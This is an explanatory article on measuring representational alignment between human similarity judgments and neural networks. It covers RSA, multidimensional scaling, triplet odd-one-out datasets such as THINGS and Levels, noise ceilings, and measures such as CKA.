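# Measuring representational alignment between humans and neural networks

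## What it means for a person and a network to represent things alike

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems organise the same things in the same way. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines it more formally as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information processing systems agree. The systems may be two people, a person and a monkey, or, as here, a person and an artificial neural network, which is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal connections. Researchers usually measure alignment by presenting the same photographs or words to both systems and checking whether items that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Psychologists care about alignment because a network that organises photographs as people do could serve as a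 model of the mind in experiments. Some people who work on AI safety hope that such a network would also be easier to understand and correct. One account of meaningful human control over AI systems lists compatible representations among its conditions.

### Things as points, likeness as distance

A researcher might show a person and a network photographs of a dog, a fish, an apple and a car. Each item shown to both is called a stimulus. Most people who rate how different the photographs are will rate the dog and the fish as fairly similar, the apple as more different from them, and the car as the most different, even without instructions about which features to use.

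A researcher can read a network's internal states. The network consists of units, also called neurons, each of which does a small calculation and produces one number, its activation. The units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. When a photograph enters the network, the activations across one layer form a list of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the photograph. With two units, the list is a pair of numbers that can be plotted as a point on paper. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the distance between two points is calculated the same way, by squaring the difference on each unit, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brain regions in the same way, with one dimension for each neuron and one point for each pattern of activity. A list of numbers that places a stimulus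 as a point in a space is called an embedding. A network's activations can serve directly as an embedding, but a researcher has to construct one for a person.

The numbers below are invented. They show one person's ratings beside the distances inside two imaginary two-unit networks.

| Pair | Person's rating of difference (0–10) | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, fish | 2 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
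| fish, apple | 6 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| dog, apple | 7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| apple, car | 8 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| dog, car | 9 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| fish, car | 10 | 8.6 | 5.1 |

Network A puts the six pairs in the same order as the person. Network B nearly reverses that order and places the dog very close to the car. This could happen if the network had learned to rely on backgrounds and the dog and the car were both on a street. Each column can be arranged as a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with the stimuli along both sides that gives the distance between every pair within one system.

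Treating similarity as distance is a simplification that psychologists have objected to for decades. Distance is the same in both directions, but people find it more natural to say that 101 is like 100 than that 100 is like 101. The main rival account, which compares lists of features, handles this asymmetry better. Hahn, Chater and Richardson (2003), in *Similarity as transformation*, argue that both accounts are too simple for faces, sentences or scenes, because people represent these as parts related to one another. Most comparisons of people with networks still use distances because they are easy to compute for both, so they miss any aspect of human similarity that a distance cannot express.

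### Why neurons do not pair up

A more direct test would be to find the unit in the network that corresponds to a given neuron in the person and see whether the two respond alike. However, a one-to-one pairing is impossible when the numbers of units differ, as they do even among well-known image networks trained on the same collection of photographs. The last hidden layer (the last one before the output) has 4,096 units in VGG, 2,048 in ResNet and 1,024 in GoogLeNet.

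A unit's place in the list is also arbitrary. Network A in the table has the dog at (1, 2) and the fish at (2, 1). Swapping its two units gives all four stimuli new coordinates but doesn't change any distance in the table. Rotating the axes also preserves the distances, although each unit now responds to a mixture of what the two responded to before. Single units are also hard to interpret. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which the same neurons appeared to encode song titles when researchers studied them with one dataset and dates of historical events when they used another. In most studies of human judgment, the researcher has only a person's answers and no neurons to match.

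Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that matching units across systems is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data. Comparing distances between stimuli avoids this matching. Each system gets its own table of distances, computed only from its own states or answers, and the two tables have the same rows and columns because the stimuli are the same. Neuroscientists call correlating these tables representational similarity analysis (RSA).

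*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* uses cities as an analogy. Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo could have similar layouts even though they differ enormously in area. Someone who knows only the distances between landmarks within each city, such as from the station to the market and from the market to the river, can compare the two layouts without laying one map over the other.

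Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman set out this idea in 1970 under the name second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a correspondence that preserves structure. A first-order isomorphism would require each representation to resemble its object, so something in the head would have to be dog-like when a person thinks of a dog. *Renewing the respect for similarity* objects that this only postpones the problem. Something would still have to interpret the inner copy. A second-order isomorphism requires less. If a dog is more like a fish than like a car, the representation of the dog should be closer to that of the fish than to that of the car, whatever the representations are made of. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* describes the correspondence as one of "relations among relations".

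Shepard was concerned with the match between a mind and the world. Researchers today mostly apply his idea to the match between two systems, and *The topology of representational geometry* uses his term for the step of comparing two dissimilarity matrices. But two systems can have the same distances for different reasons. One may put the dog near the fish because both are animals, and another because neither photograph contains a straight edge. With four stimuli, nobody could tell which reason applied, and Sucholutsky and colleagues concede that such methods leave open how to establish that two representations capture the same information about the world.

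Shepard also supplied the standard way of turning a person's answers into an embedding, called multidimensional scaling. The procedure places the stimuli as points in a space of few dimensions, often two, and compares the distances between them with the person's similarity judgments. It then moves the points to reduce the mismatch and repeats until further moves stop helping. The version that Shepard published in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal refined in 1964 needs only a ranking of the pairs by similarity. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* calls this the breakthrough, because earlier methods had to convert such rankings into true distances first, using assumptions that researchers found unsatisfactory. The resulting map shows how a person arranges the stimuli without requiring any access to the brain.

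### One problem, met three times

Cognitive scientists came to the question by studying differences between people. John Locke had already considered whether two people might experience the same colour differently. Later psychologists asked whether speakers of different languages, or children and adults, categorise the world differently. They could not observe representations directly, so they inferred them from behaviour, a method that also works well for systems of any kind.

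Neuroscientists can record single neurons in a monkey with electrodes and blood flow in a human brain with a scanner, but they cannot translate one recording into the other. In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed monkeys and humans the same pictures of objects and measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. For each species, they built a dissimilarity matrix, which records how differently the region responds to each pair of pictures, and found that the two matrices agreed. Kriegeskorte and Kievit acknowledge that mathematical and cognitive psychologists had used behavioural data to study such patterns of dissimilarity long before anyone applied the idea to brain activity.

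Machine learning researchers had practical reasons to align or compare representations. Large networks are expensive to train, so engineers train small "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", and some also train the student to reproduce which inputs the teacher places close together. Other researchers wanted to represent photographs and captions in one space, so that a picture of a dog would be close to the word "dog". Others wanted to know whether two networks with different designs had learned the same thing.

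Sucholutsky and colleagues found results on representational alignment scattered under names such as latent space alignment, concept alignment, systems alignment and representational similarity. They also found duplicated work. In 2023, for instance, machine-learning researchers mapped image representations onto text representations with what amounts to linear regression, which neuroscientists already used to map between network activations and brain responses.

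### Five components, three aims

Sucholutsky and 32 co-authors proposed a framework to give the three fields a shared vocabulary. The framework, published in its final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025, divides a study of representational alignment into five components, each of which the researcher at least partly controls.

The data are the stimuli. The systems process the stimuli, and each can be described mathematically as a function that turns a stimulus into an internal state. The measurements are what the researcher records of that state, such as a person's ratings, a brain scan, or the activations of a chosen layer. A researcher with access to a network can in principle record its whole state, but nobody can do this for a person. The researcher then computes embeddings from the measurements to make them comparable, or uses the measurements unchanged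 as the embeddings. The alignment function, δ(V, W), takes two embeddings, V and W, and returns one number. That number may express agreement, as a correlation does, or disagreement, with zero for a perfect match.

Studies use these components in three ways. Measuring alignment means computing how alike two systems are without changing either one. Bridging means finding a shared space for two systems, as when neuroscientists map several people's brain responses into common coordinates before averaging them. Increasing alignment means changing at least one system, or the way the researcher reads it, to raise the measured alignment. These categories can overlap. The paper notes that RSA can count as a kind of implicit bridging, since it converts two incompatible spaces into compatible tables.

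Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) made a fairly early comparison of people with image networks in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. They collected six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. For the animals and the network VGG, the components of the comparison were as follows.

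| Component | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 120 photographs of animals | the same 120 photographs |
| System | online participants | VGG, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories |
| Measurement | ten ratings of each pair, from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar") | 4,096 activations per photograph, from the last hidden layer |
| Embedding | a 120 × 120 table of average ratings | a 120 × 120 table of inner products |
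| Alignment function | correlation between the two tables, expressed as variance explained | (the same calculation) |

An inner product multiplies two lists of activations unit by unit and adds up the results, so it is large when two photographs drive the same units in the same direction. Euclidean distance gave essentially identical results. Each of the six sets had 120 photographs, or 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings. In total, more than 1,200 participants gave 428,400 ratings.

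The network's table explained 58% of the variance in the human one for animals, 51% for automobiles, 37% for the mixed set, 27% each for fruits and vegetables, and only 19% for furniture. Disagreement among the raters cannot account for the low furniture figure, because their ratings were more consistent for furniture than for fruits (reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.57). When Peterson and colleagues ran multidimensional scaling on the animals, the human map showed distinct clusters, and a tree built from the same ratings looked like an intuitive taxonomy. The network's map and tree showed no such clusters or taxonomy, even though its table explained more than half the variance in the human one.

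Each row of the table records a decision that affected the numbers. The measurement row matters a good deal. In AlexNet, an older and shallower network, agreement with people rose from layer to layer, peaked at the last hidden layer and fell at the outputs. The embedding row matters too. Peterson and colleagues then gave each of VGG's units a weight fitted to the human ratings. With the same photographs, people and network, this raised the animal score from 58% to 84%, or to 74% in a stricter check where no photograph used for fitting appeared in the test. In the framework's terms, the study had moved from measuring alignment to increasing it.

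The human similarity ratings average the answers of different people, so the "person" compared with the network is a composite. Ratings are also behaviour, from which researchers have to infer a representation. Peterson and colleagues justify this inference by noting that any set of pairwise similarities implies some representation that would produce it. But the inferred representation depends on what researchers measure. Kriegeskorte and Kievit compared a matrix from human inferior temporal cortex with one from human judgments of the same objects. Both separated animate things from inanimate ones and faces from bodies, but the judgments also separated human from nonhuman and natural from man-made. A network could therefore match one of these human matrices better than the other.

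### The same answers from different workings

Behavioural alignment is agreement between two systems' outputs, whatever representations produce them. It is easier to check than representational alignment, so it may be unclear why anyone would study the internal representations of a network that already gives the same answers as people.

Sucholutsky and colleagues reply with an example from computing. Bubblesort sorts a list by going through it repeatedly and swapping neighbouring elements that are out of order. Quicksort picks one element, moves everything smaller to one side of it and everything larger to the other, and then sorts each side in the same way. Given the same numbers, both return the same sorted list, so you can't tell from the output which one ran.

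The same could be true of networks A and B from the first table. Both might label all four photographs correctly, even though network B places the dog next to the car, because labeling requires only that the four points be distinguishable. The difference might first appear when network B mistakes a dog in a blurred or unusual photograph for a car, which no person would do.

It is safer to infer agreement in behaviour from agreement in representation than the reverse. A system's output depends on its representation and on its mapping, the step that turns the representation into an answer. If two systems give different answers, their representations differ, their mappings differ, or both. If they share a mapping, perfect agreement in representation guarantees perfect agreement in behaviour, so a single difference in behaviour shows that their representations do not agree perfectly. Real systems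 rarely share a mapping or agree perfectly, so systems with similar early representations can diverge in later processing and produce different outputs. Better performance does not necessarily bring closer agreement with people either. In one comparison that Sucholutsky and colleagues cite, the networks that recognised objects more accurately often agreed less well with human judgments.

They conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary for aligned outputs nor enough to guarantee them. They still think it worth pursuing, because a system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to output, and because outputs alone cannot show whether a model shares human aims or only appears to within a narrow test. The second reason matters most for safety, but when the human side of the comparison consists of ratings, a network can score highly by learning to reproduce them,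 so its representations may also only appear to match people's. It is therefore unclear whether a higher score shows only that the network has become good at imitating human judgments, or whether it also helps an overseer, meaning a person who must predict a model's behaviour, notice its errors and correct them.

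## Choosing stimuli and collecting human similarity judgments

Peterson and colleagues found that their network's similarity scores matched human judgments far better for animals than for furniture, so the choice of photographs alone can greatly change a result. Before computing anything, a researcher has to decide which stimuli to show, what task to give participants, and whom to recruit.

### What a set of stimuli can separate

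Suppose a researcher uses four photographs of animals in meadows and four of vehicles on roads. These form 28 pairs, of which 12 are within a group and 16 combine an animal with a vehicle. People will judge the pairs within a group to be similar and the mixed pairs to be different. A network that responds only to how green a photograph is will produce almost the same dissimilarity matrix, because greenness and being an animal always occur together in this set. Adding a cow on a road and a car in a field would show the difference between the network's responses and people's judgments.

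Many features of natural objects occur together. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) argue that experiments with few stimuli or few categories cannot establish which of these features organise human judgments. Small sets have nevertheless been the norm. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* used 92 coloured images of people, animals, and natural and artificial objects, cut out of their backgrounds and placed on grey. This prevents backgrounds such as meadows and roads from affecting how similar the images seem. But the cut-outs look unlike the ordinary photographs on which most networks train, so a poor match between a network and human judgments might partly reflect the unfamiliar format.

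Findings from a restricted range of stimuli can also fail to hold more widely. Hebart and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed hundreds of kinds of object, and confirmed much of an established map of which areas respond more to large or small objects. But parts of one region responded more to large objects, contrary to earlier studies. The researchers could not say why, though they noted that the earlier studies had covered a smaller range of sizes.

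THINGS, the database behind that work, was designed for broad coverage. It has 26,107 photographs of 1,854 object concepts. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes the concepts as a systematic sample of concrete nouns that people can picture and name in American English. The photographs show objects in natural scenes, and the concepts fall into 27 broader categories such as vehicles, food and body parts. Collections made for training networks are less even. ImageNet, which sorts about 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories, has many dogs and no category for people. In MSCOCO, another such collection, 80 categories dominate, and some, such as dogs and frisbees, often appear together.

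Broad stimulus sets also have drawbacks. The list of nouns carries the biases of American English, as Hebart and colleagues acknowledge, and still photographs leave out movement. The similarity judgments use only one photograph for each concept, so a judgment about "dog" is about one particular dog. A random draw from 1,854 concepts also seldom yields three things of the same kind, so studying fine distinctions requires a dense set from one domain. *Core dimensions of human material perception*, for example, is based on 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of 200 materials.

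Researchers also have to choose the format of the stimuli. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 captions describing them. Captions omit some visual details, so comparing the two sets of judgments helps show how much perceived similarity depends on how a picture looks.

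### Ratings, arrangements and odd-one-out choices

Researchers mostly collect similarity judgments with one of three tasks. The table shows what it would take to cover 100 stimuli once with each.

| Task | What the person does | Answers needed for 100 stimuli | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | gives each pair a number, for example from 0 to 10 | 4,950 ratings | people use the scale in the same way |
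| Multi-arrangement | drags images around a screen so that distance shows similarity | one full arrangement gives 4,950 distances | a flat layout can express the similarities |
| Odd-one-out | picks the one of three items that is least like the other two | 161,700 choices | the most similar pair determines the choice |

Ratings are the most direct of these methods, but people use scales differently. One person might rate the difference between a dog and a fish as 2 and that between a dog and a car as 9, while a more cautious person gives 4 and 6, even though they agree about the order. If the first person rates only the dog and the fish, and the second rates only a lion and a tiger and gives them a 4, the combined table will make the lion and the tiger look less alike than the dog and the fish. Collecting several ratings of each pair reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

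Multi-arrangement is quick because moving one image changes its distance to all the others. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses two datasets of this kind, each from 20 people. One has 118 photographs, or 6,903 pairs. The other has two sets of 144 photographs, with three photographs of each of 48 kinds of object in each set. One drawback is that the screen is flat, so no one can place four images equally far from one another, even if they seem equally different. Asking for several arrangements of different subsets helps. The person also sees many images at once, so the most obvious way of dividing them may determine the whole layout.

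In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images, called a triplet, and picks the one least like the other two. If someone picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, they judge the cat and the dog to be more alike than either is to the candelabra. People who see the same similarities but would use a rating scale differently would make the same choice, so the researcher doesn't have to reconcile their scales. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people don't need to be able to report how similar two things seem to them. However, each choice carries little information, because it gives only two comparisons and doesn't distinguish a near tie from an obvious choice.

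A related task gives people a reference object and asks which of several candidates is most like it. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) speculate in *VICE*, without testing the idea, that people doing this task compare the candidates only on the reference's most prominent feature. They suggest that people are less likely to rely on a single feature when shown three objects with no reference, because they then have to consider all three pairs.

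### How the third object changes the answer

The third object in a triplet provides a context for comparing the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, illustrate this with a tomato and milk. If the third object is a table, people tend to pair the tomato with the milk because both are food. If it is wine, they may pair the milk with the wine because both are drinks. In a triplet of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

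A single set of distances can reproduce the first two choices if milk lies closer to wine than to the tomato, and closer to the tomato than to the table. So a context effect does not always mean that the person's sense of similarity has shifted. The lipstick and the rock are harder to account for, because the answer depends on whether the person thinks of colour or use.

A researcher can calculate a pair's similarity by averaging the share of people who group the two objects together over many third objects. Suppose 90% of people pair the tomato with the milk when the third object is a table, and 20% do so when it is wine. The average over these two contexts is 55%. It would be higher in a set with more furniture and lower in a set of drinks, even with the same people and the same two photographs. A similarity value from triplets therefore depends on the stimulus set as well as the pair.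 Hebart and colleagues treat this dependence as useful, since averaging over a broad set approximates similarity without a particular context, while restricting the third object to, say, animals shows how people compare things in that context.

### Sampling from a billion triplets

The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of stimuli. For the 1,854 objects in THINGS it is

1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 ÷ 6 = 1,060,412,604,

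or about 1.06 billion. The division by six is there because the same three objects can appear in six orders. Nobody has collected them all. In the first release, Zheng and colleagues had judgments on 1,450,119 random triplets, about 0.14% of the total (later papers give 1.46 million). The release that Hebart and colleagues describe has 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people, or about 0.44%.

Researchers sample triplets partly because of cost. Muttenthaler and colleagues report in *VICE* that workers received half a US cent per response and ten cents for each completed task. If one task was a block of 20 triplets, each judgment cost about one cent in pay. At that rate, the first release cost about $14,500 and the larger one $47,000, while the full billion triplets would have cost more than $10 million.

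There are 1,717,731 pairs of objects, and each triplet contains three pairs, so a pair appears only about 2.5 times on average in the first release and about 8 times in the larger one, with 1,852 possible third objects to complete the triplet. Counting how often people kept a pair together would give a very noisy similarity value, so researchers instead fit an embedding to all the choices together. This can work because objects share properties, so people's choices about a beetle among tools help predict the choices they would make about an ant.

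*VICE* includes a formula for planning such a study. Let m be the number of objects and d the number of dimensions in the embedding, and let each object take one of k + 1 levels on each dimension. To keep the embedding's true error rate from exceeding its error on the collected data by more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (m · d · ln(k + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

triplets. The requirement grows with the number of objects times the number of dimensions, which is far slower than the cube. With the values suggested in *VICE* (k = 4, δ = 0.001, ε = 0.1) and the 49 dimensions that Zheng and colleagues found in the first release, THINGS would need about 7.3 million triplets, more than anyone has collected. But the formula covers the worst case, and in practice less was enough. Hebart and colleagues found that predictions of people's choices had already stopped improving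 at 1.46 million. The extra data mainly helped with finer distinctions. Estimates of similarity within a category, such as among animals or among vehicles, improved for seven of eight independent sets of ratings.

With a small set of objects, researchers can collect judgments for every possible triplet. Zheng and colleagues did this with 48 objects, each from a different common category, collecting two or three answers for each of the 17,296 triplets.

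### How researchers compute a noise ceiling

People who see the same triplet often disagree, so no model can predict every answer. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that disagreement. Estimating it requires showing the same triplet to several people, but in the main THINGS data only one person judged each triplet.

*VICE* illustrates the noise ceiling, the best average accuracy a model can reach, with two triplets. If people's choices among three objects split 20%, 30% and 50%, a model does best by always choosing the third object, which is right half the time. If they split 10%, 80% and 10%, the best possible accuracy is 80%. The noise ceiling for the two triplets is the average, 65%. A noise ceiling is always at least one third, because the largest of three shares can't be smaller than that.

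Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, kept the 614 that still had at least 20 answers after quality checks, and got an average majority share of 67.3%. Other papers that use THINGS give slightly different figures:

- Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, give 67.22%, with a margin of 1.04 points, from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.
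- Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, give 67.8%. They had 30 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They removed one person's answer, checked whether it matched the majority of the other 29, and repeated this for everyone.
- Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, give 66.67%. This is exactly two thirds and may be a rounded value.
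- Hebart and colleagues give 68.91% for the original repeated triplets, and 68.74% and 67.67% for two newer sets.

Most of these differences are about as large as the margins of error. The method also matters, because a majority share counts each person's answer towards the majority it is compared with, which inflates agreement when there are few people. If people chose at random, the average majority share would be 56% with five people and about 43% with 25, although nobody could predict their answers better than one time in three. Leaving one person out removes this bias and gives 33% in both cases. Real answers are not random, so the inflation in the THINGS figures should be much smaller. On identical data, leaving one out can never give a higher number than the majority share, so the gap between 67.3% and 67.8% must come from differences in which answers the researchers included.

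A difference of a point or two in the ceiling matters when someone claims that a model is close to human level. A model that scores 64% has covered 92% of the distance from chance to a ceiling of 66.67%, but only 86% of the distance to a ceiling of 68.91%. Anyone comparing two papers should measure their scores against the same ceiling.

### Levels: triplets sorted by difficulty of a particular kind

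Three random objects from THINGS usually come from three different categories. A high score on such triplets shows that a network separates very different things as people do, but shows little about whether it separates one kind of bird from another. With one photograph per concept, the triplets also can't test whether a network represents two pictures of the same thing similarly.

The Levels dataset, which Muttenthaler and colleagues collected with photographs from ImageNet, covers these cases separately. It has three types of triplet:

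- Coarse triplets show three things from three different categories.
- Fine triplets show three images from the same category.
- Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

Random sampling from ImageNet would have overrepresented dogs and birds, so the researchers first merged its 1,000 classes into 717 broader ones and gave each an equal chance of selection. They recruited 508 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 473. Each session had 330 trials, took about 45 minutes, and paid £7.70 plus a £0.77 bonus. The researchers told participants that they could base their choices on meaning or appearance. Sixteen catch trials, on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed, checked whether participants were paying attention. The researchers excluded 19 people who got fewer than 90% of these right and another nine who too often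 failed to answer within 15 seconds.

Five people judged each triplet. One person's choice matched the majority of the other four on 61.92% of coarse triplets, 65.92% of fine ones and 89.21% of class-boundary ones. People agreed much more often that two photographs showed the same kind of thing than on which of three unrelated things was the odd one out. Networks trained to label photographs also learn class boundaries, and they did well on the class-boundary triplets but scored near chance on coarse ones. A single average over the three types would hide this difference.

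The researchers scored models against the majority answer of all five people, so the agreement figures are not strict ceilings on model scores. The majority answer varies less than one person's answer, so a model can match it more often than individuals match one another, and some models did.

Levels also records how long people took to answer. The researchers used these times as a sign of uncertainty and checked whether networks were unsure about the same triplets as people. Response times are useful because five answers per triplet can split in only five ways, from unanimity to two, two and one, and so measure disagreement only roughly.

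### Whose similarity is it?

Most of these comparisons use judgments pooled from online workers. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the larger THINGS release used 12,340 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They included 6,619 women and 4,400 men, and their mean age was 36.71, though 5,170 gave no age. According to *VICE*, all the workers for the first release were in the United States. They could do as many blocks of 20 triplets as they liked, so those who did more have more weight in the pooled data.

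Zheng and colleagues discarded 8.65% of the triplets in the first release because the workers had answered unusually fast, favoured one position on the screen or left answers empty. These checks remove people who were clicking at random, but may also remove a few who answered quickly and sincerely.

No one has shown with these data how well the results generalize to other cultures. The list of objects comes from American English, and the Levels study recruited only people aged 18 to 50 who were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Muttenthaler and colleagues name systematic differences between individuals and cultures as a limitation of the study. *VICE* raises the same concern about expertise, since a chef may sort foods differently from other people and a linguist probably has a more complex representation of adjectives. These differences are plausible, but neither paper measures them.

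There is better evidence that individuals differ. Hebart and colleagues gave some people the same triplets twice, in a set of 37,000 judgments, and estimated a ceiling of 86.34% for predicting a person's choices from that person's own answers. The ceilings between people were about 68%. The repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so some people may have remembered their first answer, and they treat 86.34% as an upper bound for this reason. Even so, the 18-point gap suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS comes from fairly stable differences between people rather than from carelessness or indecision.

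Pooling treats both inconsistency within a person and differences between people as noise, and Zheng and colleagues state that their model does not separate the two. If 55% of people pair the tomato with the lipstick and 45% with the rock, a model that learns the majority answer is right 55% of the time. But for an overseer who always pairs the tomato with the rock because both can be thrown, the model is wrong every time on that triplet. A model could therefore reach the noise ceiling for the population and still be a poor match for the person who has to supervise it.

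The large datasets cannot fill this gap, because each THINGS worker judged only about 380 triplets on average out of a billion possible ones. A researcher interested in one overseer would have to collect that person's judgments. At the pace of the Levels sessions, judging all the triplets would take one person about 39 hours for 48 objects and about 16 hours for 36. Multi-arrangement is more practical because it can give a full matrix for each person in far less time. However, researchers often average those matrices too, as *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* did with its 16 volunteers.

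## Comparing dissimilarity matrices and choosing a measure

After turning human judgments into a dissimilarity matrix, a researcher can correlate it with a matrix from the network. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced this method under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. Other measures use the same activations but sometimes rank the same models differently, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

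### RSA step by step

The researcher first chooses a layer, and because nobody knows in advance which will match people best, it is common to try them all. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) did this with brain scans of people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, and took each model's highest score over its layers. The highest score is partly luck, so it tends to overstate the match. Suppose each of a network's 20 layers has a true correlation of 0.30 with the human matrix, and chance error typically shifts each estimate by 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.39 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours networks with more layers. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned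 Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer on one set of stimuli and reporting its score on another.

A language model produces a separate list of activations for each token, or piece of text, so researchers must also choose how to represent the whole text. Ismayilzada and colleagues tried both the last token's activations and the average over all tokens.

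The second step is to compute a distance for every pair of stimuli. Mehta and Bonner use the correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two lists of activations. This distance depends on which units respond more than others, but not on how strongly the layer responds overall. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) have a correlation distance of zero, even though the Euclidean distance between them is about 34.

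The table has n² entries for n stimuli. The diagonal contains only zeros, since no stimulus differs from itself, and the half below it repeats the half above. The researcher therefore lists only the n(n − 1)/2 distances in the upper triangle. In the fourth step, the researcher correlates this list with the one from the human matrix. The numbers below are invented and cover the same four photographs as before.

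| Pair | Human distance | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, fish | 0.30 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| dog, apple | 0.80 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| dog, car | 0.90 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| fish, apple | 0.70 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| fish, car | 0.95 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| apple, car | 0.85 | 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. With m pairs and squared rank differences that sum to D, it is

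1 − 6D / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 20) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 120/210 ≈ 0.43.

The dog-car pair accounts for nearly half of the disagreement. The person considers it one of the most different pairs, but the model places the dog and the car closer together than the dog and the fish.

Other measures give different values for the same two lists. Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the distances, is 0.32. Kendall's tau takes every two distances in the list and checks whether both systems put them in the same order. They agree in 10 of 15 cases and disagree in 5, so tau is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. The cosine between the lists is 0.95, but distances are never negative, so the cosine is high for almost any two such lists. It would be 0.87 even if the model's six distances were rearranged into the opposite order to the person's. Using only the upper triangle matters for a similar reason. Correlating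 the full tables, including the zeros, would raise Pearson's correlation from 0.32 to 0.84.

A rank correlation suits human ratings because it doesn't depend on how people space their answers along a scale. But it is not differentiable, as Sucholutsky and colleagues note, so a researcher who wants to train a network towards the human matrix needs a measure such as Pearson's correlation instead.

### How far to trust the number

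The fifth step is to find out how much the score depends on the particular stimuli. In a bootstrap, the researcher randomly draws a new set of the same size from the original stimuli, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the correlation. Mehta and Bonner repeated this process 1,000 times. The spread of the resulting correlations gives a confidence interval.

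Resampling should draw stimuli rather than pairs, because the pairs are not independent. In the example, moving the dog changes three of the six distances. A stimulus drawn twice also forms a pair with itself, at distance zero in both systems, and these pairs must be excluded for the same reason as the diagonal. Mehta and Bonner kept the participants and the trained networks fixed while resampling, so their intervals show how much the scores might change with new photographs, but not with new people.

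Four stimuli are far too few to support a conclusion. The labels dog, fish, apple and car can be attached to the model's four points in 24 ways, and 6 of them give a correlation of 0.43 or higher. A model that placed the photographs without regard to what they show would therefore reach that correlation a quarter of the time.

The last step is to compare the score with the noise ceiling. For RSA, researchers estimate the ceiling by correlating people's matrices with one another. If the ceiling were 0.60, a score of 0.43 would be about 72% of the highest score a model could reach. Ismayilzada and colleagues divide each score by the ceiling for that participant and report the median over participants. Division makes scores from noisy and clean data easier to compare, but it magnifies errors. With a ceiling of 0.10, a chance error of 0.03 in the score becomes an error of 30 percentage points.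 A high score relative to the ceiling doesn't rule out confounded stimuli, such as photographs in which every animal stands in a green meadow.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and regression

The main alternatives use the activations directly. Let X be a table of the first system's activations, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for the second system. The researcher centres both tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

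Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, has become the standard choice in machine learning. The usual linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1. Like RSA, it can be calculated by comparing two tables, one for each system. Each table contains the inner products of the activations for every pair of stimuli, and CKA is the cosine between the tables. Alex Williams, a neuroscientist, points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. The main evidence for CKA is that it passes a test that several older measures fail. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) recounts that when researchers train two networks with the same architecture from different random starting points, linear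 CKA reliably matches their corresponding layers.

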